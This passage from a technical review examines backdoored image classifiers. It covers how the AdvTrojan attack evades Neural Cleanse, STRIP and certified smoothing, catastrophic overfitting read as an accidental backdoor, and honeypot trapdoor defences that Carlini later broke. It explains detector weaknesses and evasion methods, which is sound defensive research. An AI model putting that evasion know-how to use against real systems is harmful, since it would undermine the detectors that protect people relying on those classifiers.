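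### Neural Cleanse: searching for a small trigger

Accuracy on clean and perturbed pictures doesn't reveal the backdoor, so a cautious user might try a tool designed to find one. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, starts from the fact that an ordinary trigger reduces how much of a picture someone has to change to get a particular label. To make a clean classifier call every picture a "7", someone would have to change a large part of each picture, but a few pixels are enough if the classifier has a backdoor for that class.

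The tool takes each class $c$ in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that sends all pictures there. It describes a candidate trigger by a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The altered picture is

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta,$$

so a pixel keeps its original colour where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1. The search then minimises

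$$L(\theta,x',c)+\lambda\sum m$$

over a set of clean pictures. The first term is small when the classifier assigns the altered pictures to class $c$. The second is small when the mask covers few pixels. The tool adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the pictures.

The tool now has one mask size for each class and checks whether any is suspiciously small. For each class, it computes an *anomaly index*, which is the distance of the mask size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. It flags a class as infected if the mask is smaller than the median and the index is above 2. Suppose the ten digits need masks of 12, 60, 62, 65, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80 pixels. The median size is 68 and the median distance from it is 6.5. The tool would flag the class with the 12-pixel mask, whose index is $56/(1.4826\times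 6.5)$, or about 5.8, but not the class with the 60-pixel mask, whose index is about 0.8.

Wang and colleagues tried this on six classifiers with ordinary backdoors. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the matching clean classifiers were all below 2. On MNIST, the recovered pattern appeared in the same corner as the real trigger and had a mask size of 12, compared with 16 for the original.

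The tool did much worse on AdvTrojan. It flagged one class out of ten on MNIST, one on Fashion-MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues report miss rates (the share of combined-attack pictures that escaped detection) of 83.77%, 87.84% and 100%, respectively. They suggest that the perturbation makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. A simpler explanation is that the square alone doesn't send pictures to any class, so the shortcut the tool searches for isn't there.

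The tool may have been more useful on the two simpler data sets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, than its miss rates suggest. Its main purpose is to decide whether a classifier has a backdoor, and one flagged class is enough to signal one. A user who ran it on either of these classifiers would therefore have had a reason to reject the model. The warning could have been a false alarm, since the tool wrongly flagged 23 uninfected classes along with the infected one in one of the face-recognition models that Wang and colleagues tested. Scanning the adversarially trained twin would have helped to settle this, but Liu and colleagues give results only for the infected classifier. On CIFAR-10, the tool would have given no warning.

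### STRIP: blending each picture with others

Neural Cleanse examines the classifier before use, whereas *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) screens each incoming picture while the classifier is running. It blends the picture with many others and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. An answer that stays the same suggests that the picture contains a trigger. In the paper's example, a clean 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 gets various answers, because the mixtures look different. If the 8 has a trigger for class 7 in its corner, the classifier labels every mixture a 7.

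The method measures the variation by *entropy*. For $N$ blended copies and $M$ classes, with $p_{n,i}$ the probability that the classifier gives to class $i$ for copy $n$, the score is

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}.$$

The score is near 0 if the classifier assigns almost all the probability to one class for every copy. With ten classes, its maximum is about 3.3, which occurs when the classifier assigns every class the same probability. The user computes the score for clean pictures and sets the threshold to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. With 100 copies per picture and 2% false alarms, Gao and colleagues missed 1.1% of pictures with a square trigger on MNIST, and none with either of two triggers on CIFAR-10.

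At the same rate of false alarms, STRIP missed 80% of AdvTrojan's attacked pictures on MNIST, 93% on Fashion-MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The AdvTrojan trigger doesn't force any particular answer, so it can't keep the answer constant when the rest of the picture changes. The perturbation is unlikely to do so either, because the attacker computed it for one picture, and blending both weakens the perturbation and changes the picture. Gao and colleagues had limited their claims to triggers that send any picture to one class, and acknowledged that STRIP appears ineffective against triggers that work only on pictures from certain classes. AdvTrojan differs even more from the attacks they designed STRIP to catch.

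A detector that flagged 2% of all pictures at random would miss 98% of the attacked ones. STRIP did better than chance on MNIST, where it flagged 20% of attacked pictures and 2% of clean ones, but no better than chance on CIFAR-10. Even when Liu and colleagues let it flag 5% or 10% of clean pictures, the lowest miss rate they could reach was above 30%.

E-STRIP, which other researchers had proposed in 2020, combines the two tools. Neural Cleanse first reconstructs a likely trigger, which the user adds to pictures before blending them as in STRIP. Blending blurs the content of the pictures but reinforces the trigger, which should make a real trigger stand out. Neural Cleanse reconstructs AdvTrojan's trigger poorly, so blending obscures the trigger too, and E-STRIP did worse than STRIP alone.

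| Share of attacked pictures missed | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 83.77% | 87.84% | 100% |
| STRIP, 2% false alarms | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| E-STRIP, 2% false alarms | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues also adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a trigger and a perturbation together, but that version identified no infected class either.

### A certificate for the wrong picture

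The researchers also tried a certified defence, a smoothing method similar to that of Cohen and colleagues. They applied it to the attacked pictures, using 100 noisy copies of each. Among the pictures with a certified Euclidean radius above 0.4, the share with the right answer was 0% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.39% on CIFAR-10.

The certificate calculation started from a picture that already contained the trigger and the perturbation. The resulting certificate guarantees only that similar pictures get the same answer, even if that answer is wrong, so AdvTrojan did not break it. To protect the user, the certificate would have to start from the clean picture and extend far enough to include the attacked one.

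A radius of 0.4 is much too short for that. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean size of about 1.74. On MNIST, changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a size of 8.4. Neither figure includes the trigger. Liu and colleagues explain the result by noting that such certificates were not designed for combined attacks. The near-zero accuracies therefore add little to what the combined attack had already shown, but they do illustrate how a user can misread a certificate by mistaking a stable answer for a correct one.

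### Attackers with less access or a specific aim

In the main experiment, the attacker computed each perturbation on the infected classifier, but an attacker may not have access to that classifier once somebody else is running it. Liu and colleagues therefore added the trigger to images, computed the perturbations on a separately trained ordinary classifier, and tested the infected classifier on the resulting images. Its accuracy was 10.76% on MNIST, 7.73% on Fashion-MNIST and 1.37% on CIFAR-10. The transferred perturbations were only a little less effective than those computed on the infected classifier.

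The transfer somewhat supports the fragile-features explanation of AdvTrojan. The strength of that support depends on whether the infected classifier had learned to copy this same ordinary classifier, which the paper doesn't make clear.

The attack also worked with two simpler methods, FGSM and the *basic iterative method*, which is essentially PGD without the random starting point. On triggered pictures, accuracy was the same under the basic iterative method as under PGD at every budget. FGSM takes only a single step and, as expected, lowered accuracy less, but accuracy still dropped considerably as the budget grew.

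Making the classifier output a particular wrong class was much harder. The researchers took each class in turn as the target and attacked pictures from the other nine.

| Share of attacked pictures assigned to the target | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest target class | 9.62% | 8.83% | 52.19% |
| Easiest target class | 71.79% | 53.76% | 87.01% |
| Average over the ten targets | 32% | 26% | 70% |

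On MNIST, the classifier still labeled an average of 62% of the pictures in this experiment correctly, compared with only 1.27% under the untargeted attack. Success also varied greatly by target digit. The attacker could turn other digits into an 8 in most cases, but into a 0 in fewer than one in ten. Ordinary backdoors produce a chosen wrong answer far more reliably, and Gu and colleagues achieved success rates of at least 99.9% for every pair of digits. An attacker who wants a stop sign read as a speed limit sign would therefore gain stealth with AdvTrojan but lose some control over the classifier's answer.

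Liu and colleagues attribute the higher rates on CIFAR-10 to its larger pictures, which give the attacker more values to change. They infer that applications that use even larger pictures, such as face recognition and autonomous driving, are more vulnerable. Three data sets are weak evidence for that, especially since the CIFAR-10 experiment also used a different network and a much smaller budget per pixel, and its pictures are harder to classify even without an attack.

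A direct test on larger pictures used Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs of about 300 by 200 pixels. The combined attack reduced accuracy to 0%. But the infected classifier got only 40.73% of clean pictures right, and 12.30% of perturbed ones. Few users would accept such a classifier, let alone believe it to be robust. The experiment confirms that the combined attack works on larger pictures, but it provides little evidence about whether the backdoor could go unnoticed in a classifier good enough to use.

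Another experiment used *federated learning*, in which several participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. One malicious participant sent updates derived from an infected classifier, and ten honest ones each trained on a random tenth of the data. On CIFAR-10, the shared model scored around 65% on clean pictures and on pictures with the trigger alone, over 40% on perturbed pictures, and about 12% under the combined attack. The results were similar whether the server averaged the updates or used Krum, a rule meant to resist malicious participants.

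So the backdoor can reach a model whose owner never handled the attacker's data. But the effect is less clear-cut than in the main experiments, because clean accuracy was about 24 points lower. We can't tell how much of that loss came from the attack and how much from federated training, because we don't have the same model's accuracy when every participant is honest.

### What nobody has tested

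The accuracy figures come from small networks and from attacks that all follow the gradient. Liu and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, a good test for gradient masking. AutoAttack would probably have lowered the 39.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 somewhat. A large drop would matter more, because it would show that the classifier is fragile even without the trigger and that a user could discover this with a better test.

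The detectors also date from 2019 (Neural Cleanse and STRIP) and 2020 (E-STRIP). Researchers have since published well over a hundred other defences, but no other group seems to have replicated AdvTrojan or tested a newer detector against it. The large comparisons of recent years leave it out. Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments with 16 defences against five attacks, and *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) tested 16 backdoor-removal methods against eight attacks.

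The omission fits a wider pattern of narrow testing. Abad and colleagues found that researchers mostly test defences on a few well-known attacks, and that the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021. Only about 58% of the defences they reviewed had been tested against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. AdvTrojan's success against three detectors is good evidence that those detectors depend on a trigger tied to one class. It doesn't show how a detector built on another principle would perform, such as one that examines a network's internal features, where AdvTrojan's trigger has a visible effect.

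Results on small pictures may not carry over to larger ones, for attacks or defences. Abad and colleagues found that several defences worked well on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes. On ImageNet, only one of the defences they tested both suppressed the backdoors and kept the classifier accurate.

The nearest thing to independent support comes from *Amplification trojan network*, which adds a component that amplifies perturbations. Without the component, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly classified 86.17% of CIFAR-10 images perturbed by a ten-step attack. With it, accuracy fell to 7.12%. The first figure is higher than the best AutoAttack score on the leaderboard at 8/255, so the test was probably easier. The experiment still shows that planted behaviour can undo adversarial training in a network that another group trained. But a user could find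 the added component by inspecting the model's architecture, whereas AdvTrojan doesn't need one.

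## Catastrophic overfitting: robustness to one attack and to no other

A classifier can pass a perturbation test and still be fragile without the attacker, trigger and poisoned data that AdvTrojan needs, because its owner took a shortcut in training. Adversarial training with PGD is slow because each attack step requires another gradient calculation. *Fast adversarial training* uses a one-step attack instead, usually FGSM. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter reported that training on CIFAR-10 took 69 minutes with seven-step PGD and 12 minutes with FGSM. The FGSM-trained network classified 85.18% of clean pictures correctly, but 0.00% under a strong PGD attack at 8/255. They named this failure *catastrophic overfitting*, and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes it as a central obstacle to fast adversarial training.

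The network is usually somewhat robust at first, then abruptly stops being so. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one network through the collapse. Around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data), its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's weights more often and found that the fall took only 75 batches (the small groups of pictures used for each weight update). Clean accuracy rose over the same period, so someone who monitored only clean and FGSM accuracy would think that training had suddenly improved.

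### How one large step can miss

FGSM's single full-budget step finds the worst permitted perturbation if the loss is linear within the budget, but can miss badly if the loss curves. Suppose that, along the FGSM direction, an invented classifier's score depends on the share $t$ of the budget used:

$$\text{score}(t)=1-6t(1-t),$$

where a positive score means a correct answer. The score is 1 for the clean picture and falls as $t$ increases, so the gradient points in a harmful direction. But FGSM goes all the way to $t=1$, where the score is back to 1. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches −0.125 after one step and −0.5 after two. Training on FGSM examples cannot correct this, because its loss depends only on the score at $t=1$.

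He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, plotted a similar curve for a real image. As the FGSM step grew, the probability that the collapsed network assigned to the correct class first fell, then recovered near the full budget.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the curving by *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ within the budget:

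$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big].$$

It equals 1 if the loss is linear and is close to 0 if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. In their network, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch when the collapse happened.

### A backdoor that nobody planted

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) interprets the collapse as an accidental backdoor. The FGSM formula contains the picture's correct label $y$, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. The paper proposes that the perturbations for each class share a pattern, and that the network learns a separate pathway for getting the label from this pattern. The pattern would then work like a trigger.

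They studied two fast methods. FGSM-RS starts from a random point within the budget, while FGSM-MEP starts from a running average of earlier perturbations and penalises changes in the network's output. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255 in both training and testing. This is twice the usual budget, so the scores can't be compared with those on the leaderboard.

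| Accuracy (%) | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, best checkpoint | 54.69 | 34.31 | 26.01 | 17.85 | 12.63 |
| FGSM-RS, final | 80.80 | 76.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM-MEP, best checkpoint | 30.83 | 25.69 | 23.09 | 21.49 | 18.78 |
| FGSM-MEP, final | 88.07 | 80.03 | 11.40 | 3.74 | 0.08 |

The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. The final FGSM-RS network is more than twice as accurate under FGSM as its best checkpoint, but AutoAttack fools the final network on every picture. In a second set of FGSM-MEP results in the same paper, the best checkpoint is much more accurate, at 59.01% on clean pictures, but the final network collapses in the same way.

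These scores can be explained without a hidden label. Both final networks do slightly worse under FGSM than on clean images, which could happen if the FGSM perturbation had become harmless. The case for a trigger therefore depends on other experiments.

Zhao and colleagues compared the perturbations for different classes. Before the collapse, the perturbations formed distinct groups by class; afterwards, the groups overlapped completely. They infer that a new pathway, unrelated to the image's content, now dominates the gradient. Complete overlap is odd if each class has its own pattern, but they answer that this pattern makes up only a small part of each perturbation, at least for FGSM-MEP.

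They also tried to make the network forget the pattern. During training they kept a running average $m_y$ of the perturbation directions for each class $y$, and added the term

$$-\alpha\,\lVert \delta_{\text{sign}}-m_y\rVert_2$$

to the loss, where $\delta_{\text{sign}}$ is the direction of the current perturbation. The term rewards perturbations that differ from the class average. With it, neither method collapsed, on two networks and two data sets. The final FGSM-RS network in the table's setting reached 33.99% under ten-step PGD and 14.76% under AutoAttack. This fits the trigger explanation, but other penalties that make no reference to classes can also prevent the collapse. A direct test would extract the pattern and add it to new pictures, which Zhao and colleagues leave to future work.

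The best evidence that the perturbation carries a label comes from He and colleagues. They gave each picture a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label and checked whether the network predicted it. FGSM is designed to increase the loss for the label it is given, so an ordinary network should predict that label less than 10% of the time. A network that had collapsed at a perturbation budget of 16/255 predicted it over 90% of the time, so its predictions depended far more on the perturbation than on the picture. A network that had collapsed at 8/255 predicted it up to about 40% of the time.

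A similar effect was known before catastrophic overfitting had a name. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that networks trained on FGSM examples could do better on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and called this "label leaking". The effect disappeared with attacks that did not use the true label. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found it without true labels too. This somewhat weakens the case that the perturbations contain a hidden label, although an attack that uses the network's own prediction often uses the right label anyway.

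### How separate the pathway is

If the network gets the label through a separate pathway, removing that pathway should destroy its accuracy under FGSM without affecting its clean accuracy. He et al. tested this on a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 by removing the channel whose output varied most among the 64 in its first layer. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points from 75.9%. In a network that had not collapsed, the same operation reduced accuracy under FGSM by 2.6 points.

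The separation was less clean in a wider network, where removing one channel of 16 lowered FGSM accuracy by 92.4 points and clean accuracy by 10.4. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, found a similar overlap when they switched off the channels that reacted most to perturbations. Switching off a few restored much of the accuracy on attacked pictures, but switching off more also damaged clean accuracy. They concluded that channels do not divide neatly between the picture and the attack. Their test used perturbations computed on the intact network, so it doesn't show that the altered network would withstand a new attack.

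Pan's results are stronger evidence against a compact pathway, because the damage he found was spread across the network. He compared the weights just before and just after a collapse, then restored the 20% of blocks of weights that had changed most. Accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

These findings can both be right because they concern different abilities. One channel may be essential for recognising FGSM perturbations, even though the loss of robustness to PGD involves many weights. Removing the channel from He and colleagues' ResNet-18 barely changed its accuracy under PGD. The network became robust again only after more adversarial training, and it later collapsed again.

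### Treating the collapse as a backdoor

If the collapse resembles a backdoor, methods for removing backdoors might reverse it. Zhao and colleagues (2026) *fine-tuned* collapsed networks by training them further for one epoch on clean pictures, then resumed fast adversarial training. For FGSM-RS, fine-tuning all the weights led to a final accuracy of 34.35% under ten-step PGD and 15.11% under AutoAttack. When they fine-tuned only the first few layers, all three runs ended at 0% under both attacks.

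They describe the benefit as short-lived because the collapse tends to come back. Their results look better than that, since full fine-tuning gave stable training in all three runs for both methods. But an epoch of clean training leaves the one-step attack in place, so the conditions that led to the collapse remain. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) took a similar approach, running a few batches of PGD training whenever the network collapsed. The network lost and regained its robustness several times.

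For a more lasting remedy, Zhao and colleagues turned to the weights. Collapsed networks contained a few weights far from the average size in their layer, so they added a penalty on these outliers. Leaving out a tiny constant, it is

$$\sum_{w}\exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar w|}{\bar w}-10\right)|w-\bar w|,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average absolute weight in the layer. For a positive weight three times the average, the exponential factor is about 0.0003, so the penalty hardly matters. For one 13 times the average, the factor is about 7.4. With this penalty, FGSM-RS training stayed stable in all three runs and ended at 74.84% on clean pictures, 36.21% under ten-step PGD and 15.70% under AutoAttack. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent the collapse, and clipping the outliers did so only some of the time.

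The penalty's success suggests that extreme weights contribute to the collapse. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that these weights form a trigger pathway, but the penalty's success doesn't establish this.

### Rival explanations

Wong and colleagues first suspected that the network overfitted to perturbations in which every pixel moves by the full budget, as in plain FGSM. Starting from a random point avoids this, and in their experiments it raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 44.01%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ruled out this explanation by running PGD training with every pixel forced to the full budget, which still reached 50.64%, about the same as normal PGD training. They argued that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller on average, so the loss is closer to linear over that distance. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 worked about as well as the random start.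 A random start may only postpone the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations because the network becomes highly non-linear around each picture. Even one filter can cause this non-linearity. In a one-layer network with four filters, setting one filter to zero after the collapse raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises low alignment. It prevented the collapse in their experiments, even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone. Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs at 16/255, so its success seems to depend on the training set-up.

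The network's non-linearity explains why FGSM fails, but not why the network becomes non-linear. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the data by adding a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 picture. Each class had its own pattern, so the pattern alone identified the label. FGSM training does not normally collapse at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, but it did when the added pattern was about as strong as the budget. A much weaker pattern had little effect, and a much stronger one let the network classify robustly from the pattern alone.

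Between these extremes, a robust network needs both the pattern and the picture's ordinary content. PGD training produced a network that used both. FGSM training began the same way, but the loss curved more and more sharply until FGSM stopped working, and the network then relied on the pattern alone. When the researchers removed everything in the pictures that overlapped with the patterns, training didn't collapse at any setting they tried. They conclude that combining the two kinds of feature makes the network more non-linear, which stops FGSM from working and lets the network rely on easy, fragile features.

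This is the best causal evidence, since the researchers produced the collapse by changing one thing, but it is less certain that the same process causes the collapse in unaltered images. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images prevented the collapse at a perturbation size of 8/255 but not at 16/255. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe FGSM perturbations after the collapse as meaningless, because they look like noise and no longer match the added patterns. This only partly conflicts with He and colleagues' account, because a perturbation that looks like noise to a person can still determine the network's prediction.

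Pan's explanation concerns the weights rather than the data. He moved in a straight line from a running average of a network's weights, which was still robust, to its collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Minimizing the loss would therefore do almost nothing to undo the change. His remedy resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops. Combined with a modified fast method, it avoided collapse in four CIFAR-10 runs and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Without the reset, half the runs collapsed. Four runs is a small sample, and the reset did not fix plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts too.

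These accounts are mostly compatible. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain what pushes a network towards the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain why FGSM then fails, and Pan explains why training doesn't recover. The label in the perturbation adds an explanation for why a network can be more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean ones, as He and colleagues' network was, with 99.3% on FGSM examples and 75.9% on clean ones. The label's presence in the perturbation may be a consequence of the collapse rather than its cause, because the network's accuracy on random labels kept rising gradually after the network had lost its robustness.

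### Does "backdoor" fit?

The comparison with a backdoor works best for He and colleagues' random labels. Whoever computes the perturbation chooses a label, and the network that collapsed at 16/255 usually outputs that label. This also explains why the supposed trigger helps the network in a normal FGSM test, where the tester puts the correct label into the formula. If the tester instead put in "cat" for a picture of a dog, the network would usually answer "cat".

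In other respects the comparison is poor. Nobody planted the behaviour, and nothing is secret, since anyone with the weights can compute an FGSM perturbation. The perturbation varies from picture to picture, and no one has yet isolated a fixed pattern that works on all of them. Most importantly, a network with a backdoor behaves well until the trigger appears, whereas a collapsed network can misclassify ordinary pictures after other small changes but gives the right answer under the one attack it trained on.

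Zhao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge some of these differences and draw a closer parallel with *unlearnable examples*. These are pictures with small patterns added and their labels unchanged, so that a network trained on them learns the patterns and does badly on clean pictures. The researchers see catastrophic overfitting as a weaker form of this, since collapsed networks remain fairly accurate on clean pictures.

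They tested the parallel by using their outlier penalty on unlearnable data. With patterns of up to 4/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.50% to 86.71%, about as high as adversarial training did. At 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.57% with the penalty, compared with 86.32% with adversarial training. The two problems seem to overlap, but stronger patterns can mislead a network without producing extreme weights.

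### Why a stronger attack finds this failure and not AdvTrojan's

A collapsed network misclassifies pictures after changes that fit within the perturbation budget. Its exact robust accuracy is close to zero, so its high FGSM score is only a very loose upper bound. A stronger attack can lower that bound, as ten-step PGD did for the final FGSM-RS network. AdvTrojan's planted errors lie far outside the budget, so a stronger attack on pictures without the square would still not reach them.

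However, a stronger attack can still overestimate a collapsed network's robustness. Pan's collapsed network had a robust accuracy of 86% under three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD broke it. Two of his other collapsed networks scored about 25% under 50-step PGD and 7.5% under AutoAttack. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found a more extreme case with their added patterns on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. PGD failed to find adversarial examples after the collapse, but AutoAttack showed that the networks were not robust.

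## Honeypot defences: a backdoor planted to catch attackers

Catastrophic overfitting misdirects one-step attacks by accident, but a defender can also misdirect attacks on purpose. In computer security, a *honeypot* is a decoy that looks like an easy target, so that intruders attack it and reveal themselves. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020; first released in 2019) applied the idea to classifiers in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, planting backdoors they called *trapdoors* in their own networks. An attacker who follows the gradient towards a wrong answer should reach a trapdoor before finding one of the network's natural weaknesses. The attacked picture should then produce activations similar to the trapdoor's, and a detector can look for that similarity.

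### Planting a trapdoor and recognising it

The defender chooses a class $c$ to protect and makes a pattern, called a trapdoor, that will cause the network to assign any picture to $c$. The trapdoor is a patch of random noise, blended faintly into the picture with a mask, as in the formula for Neural Cleanse. The mask is 0.1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. We write $T_c(x)$ for the picture $x$ with the trapdoor added. Shan and colleagues used a 6-by-6 square in the bottom right corner to protect a single class, and gave each class its own set of five small squares scattered over the picture when protecting them all. The defender then trains the network as for any backdoor. At least 97% of the trapdoored pictures went to the intended class, even in a face-recognition network with 1,283 trapdoors, one for each person.

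With a mask of 0.1, the trapdoor changes each pixel by at most about 25 of its 255 steps, whereas AdvTrojan's white square can change one by all 255. Even 25 steps exceeds the usual attack budget of 8, but an attack only has to push the network's internal features in the same direction as the trapdoor does. It can use the whole picture to do this and doesn't have to reproduce the trapdoor's pattern. Unlike AdvTrojan's square, the trapdoor also causes an error by itself, which gives an attack a gradient to follow.

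After training, the defender adds the trapdoor to many pictures and averages the internal features $h$ that the network computes for them just before its last step. This average is the trapdoor's *signature*:

$$S_c=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(T_c(x))\big].$$

When the network assigns a new picture to class $c$, the detector measures the cosine similarity between the picture's internal features and $S_c$, and flags the picture if the similarity is above a threshold. Suppose a network has only three internal features and the signature $S_c$ is (0, 3, 4). A clean picture with features (4, 3, 0) has a similarity of 0.36, while an attacked one with features (1, 3, 4) has a similarity of 0.98. A threshold of 0.8 would separate them. As with STRIP, the defender sets the threshold to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

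### Detection rates

Shan and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST, CIFAR-10, and datasets of 43 kinds of traffic sign and of faces from YouTube videos. They used six attacks, each aimed at a particular wrong class. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, Elastic Net (a variant of Carlini–Wagner that measures the size of the change to a picture differently), BPDA (which estimates gradients where they are hidden) and SPSA (which takes small random steps and needs no gradient). The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the detector caught when every class had a trapdoor and 5% of clean pictures set off false alarms.

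| | FGSM | PGD | BPDA | Carlini–Wagner | Elastic Net | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 98.3% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 96.5% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | 100% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 100% |
| YouTube faces | 94.8% | 100% | 97.5% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 96.3% |

The trapdoors lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most 1.04 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught 97% of attacks on average, compared with 78% to 93% for three older detectors.

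A control experiment supports the explanation by showing that the trapdoor changed where the attacks ended up. In a traffic-sign network without a trapdoor, attacked pictures were no closer to the signature than clean ones, but in the network with the trapdoor they were clearly closer for all six attacks.

However, a false-alarm rate of 5% is high for many uses. If attackers altered one picture in every 1,000, a system that handled 10,000 pictures would flag about 10 attacked ones and 500 clean ones. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the lowest detection rate fell to 88.3%.

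### What the formal analysis assumes

Shan and colleagues also offer two theorems. Suppose that the trapdoor works on at least a share $1-\mu$ of the defender's pictures, and that the attacker's pictures come from a slightly different source. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. If an attacked picture $A(x)$ has nearly the same internal features as the trapdoored picture $T_c(x)$, then

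$$\Pr\big[f(A(x))=c\big]\ge 1-(\mu+\rho).$$

With $\mu=0.03$ and $\rho=0.05$, such an attack succeeds at least 92% of the time.

The theorem shows that pictures that resemble the trapdoor fool the network, but detection depends on the converse, that pictures that fool the network resemble the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that attackers will always follow the trapdoors, and they rely on experiments for that. The proof also treats the gap between the two sets of internal features as a small constant that is the same for every picture, which is a strong assumption about a neural network. The theorems therefore explain why a trapdoor is effective bait, but they don't guarantee detection.

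### Resisting an attack and detecting it

Readers can easily mistake a high detection rate for high robust accuracy. With the detector switched off, nearly all the attacks on the trapdoored networks succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as on networks without trapdoors. Shan and colleagues claim that the classifier and detector together catch adversarial perturbations, not that the classifier resists them.

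If an attack fools the classifier on 90 pictures out of 100 and the detector catches 97% of those, about three get past the whole system. Someone who copied the network's weights without the detector would have no protection against any of the 90. The network would also rank near the bottom of a leaderboard such as RobustBench, which scores the classifier's answers.

The claim also depended on Shan and colleagues' assumption that the attacker can see the network's weights but not its training data or the detector. They tested the defence against attackers who knew more as well, including some who knew the exact trapdoor.

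### Carlini's test of the first version

After a leading security conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defence, and Shan and colleagues gave him early access to their code. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reports that he reduced the baseline version's detection rate to 0%, even when the detector was allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%. His perturbations stayed within the original limit of 8/255.

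He also reports an AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked picture a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Shan and colleagues had reported at least 0.97 for existing attacks, and 0.76 for the strongest attacks they had adapted to the defence, which had a budget 6.3 times as large. Carlini lowered it to 0.02, which means that attacked pictures nearly always scored as less suspicious than clean ones. A defender could reverse the detector to catch these pictures, but an attacker who expected that could aim for an average score instead.

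Carlini broke the defence with ordinary gradient descent, directed at the whole system instead of the classifier alone, within two and a half hours of first reading the code. Shan and colleagues had tried an attack of the same form and failed, and Carlini could not explain why. As with the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, the designers' own failed attack was weak evidence that the defence was robust.

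Keeping the signature secret did not help either. The defence works only if ordinary adversarial examples resemble the signature, so anyone who can make such examples can estimate the signature from them.

### The amended defence

Shan and colleagues included Carlini's attacks in the final version of their paper and agreed that the attacks "effectively break" the basic defence. They proposed that the detector compare only a random selection of neurons, which could come from several layers and which the defender could change at any time. They also proposed giving each class several trapdoors instead of one.

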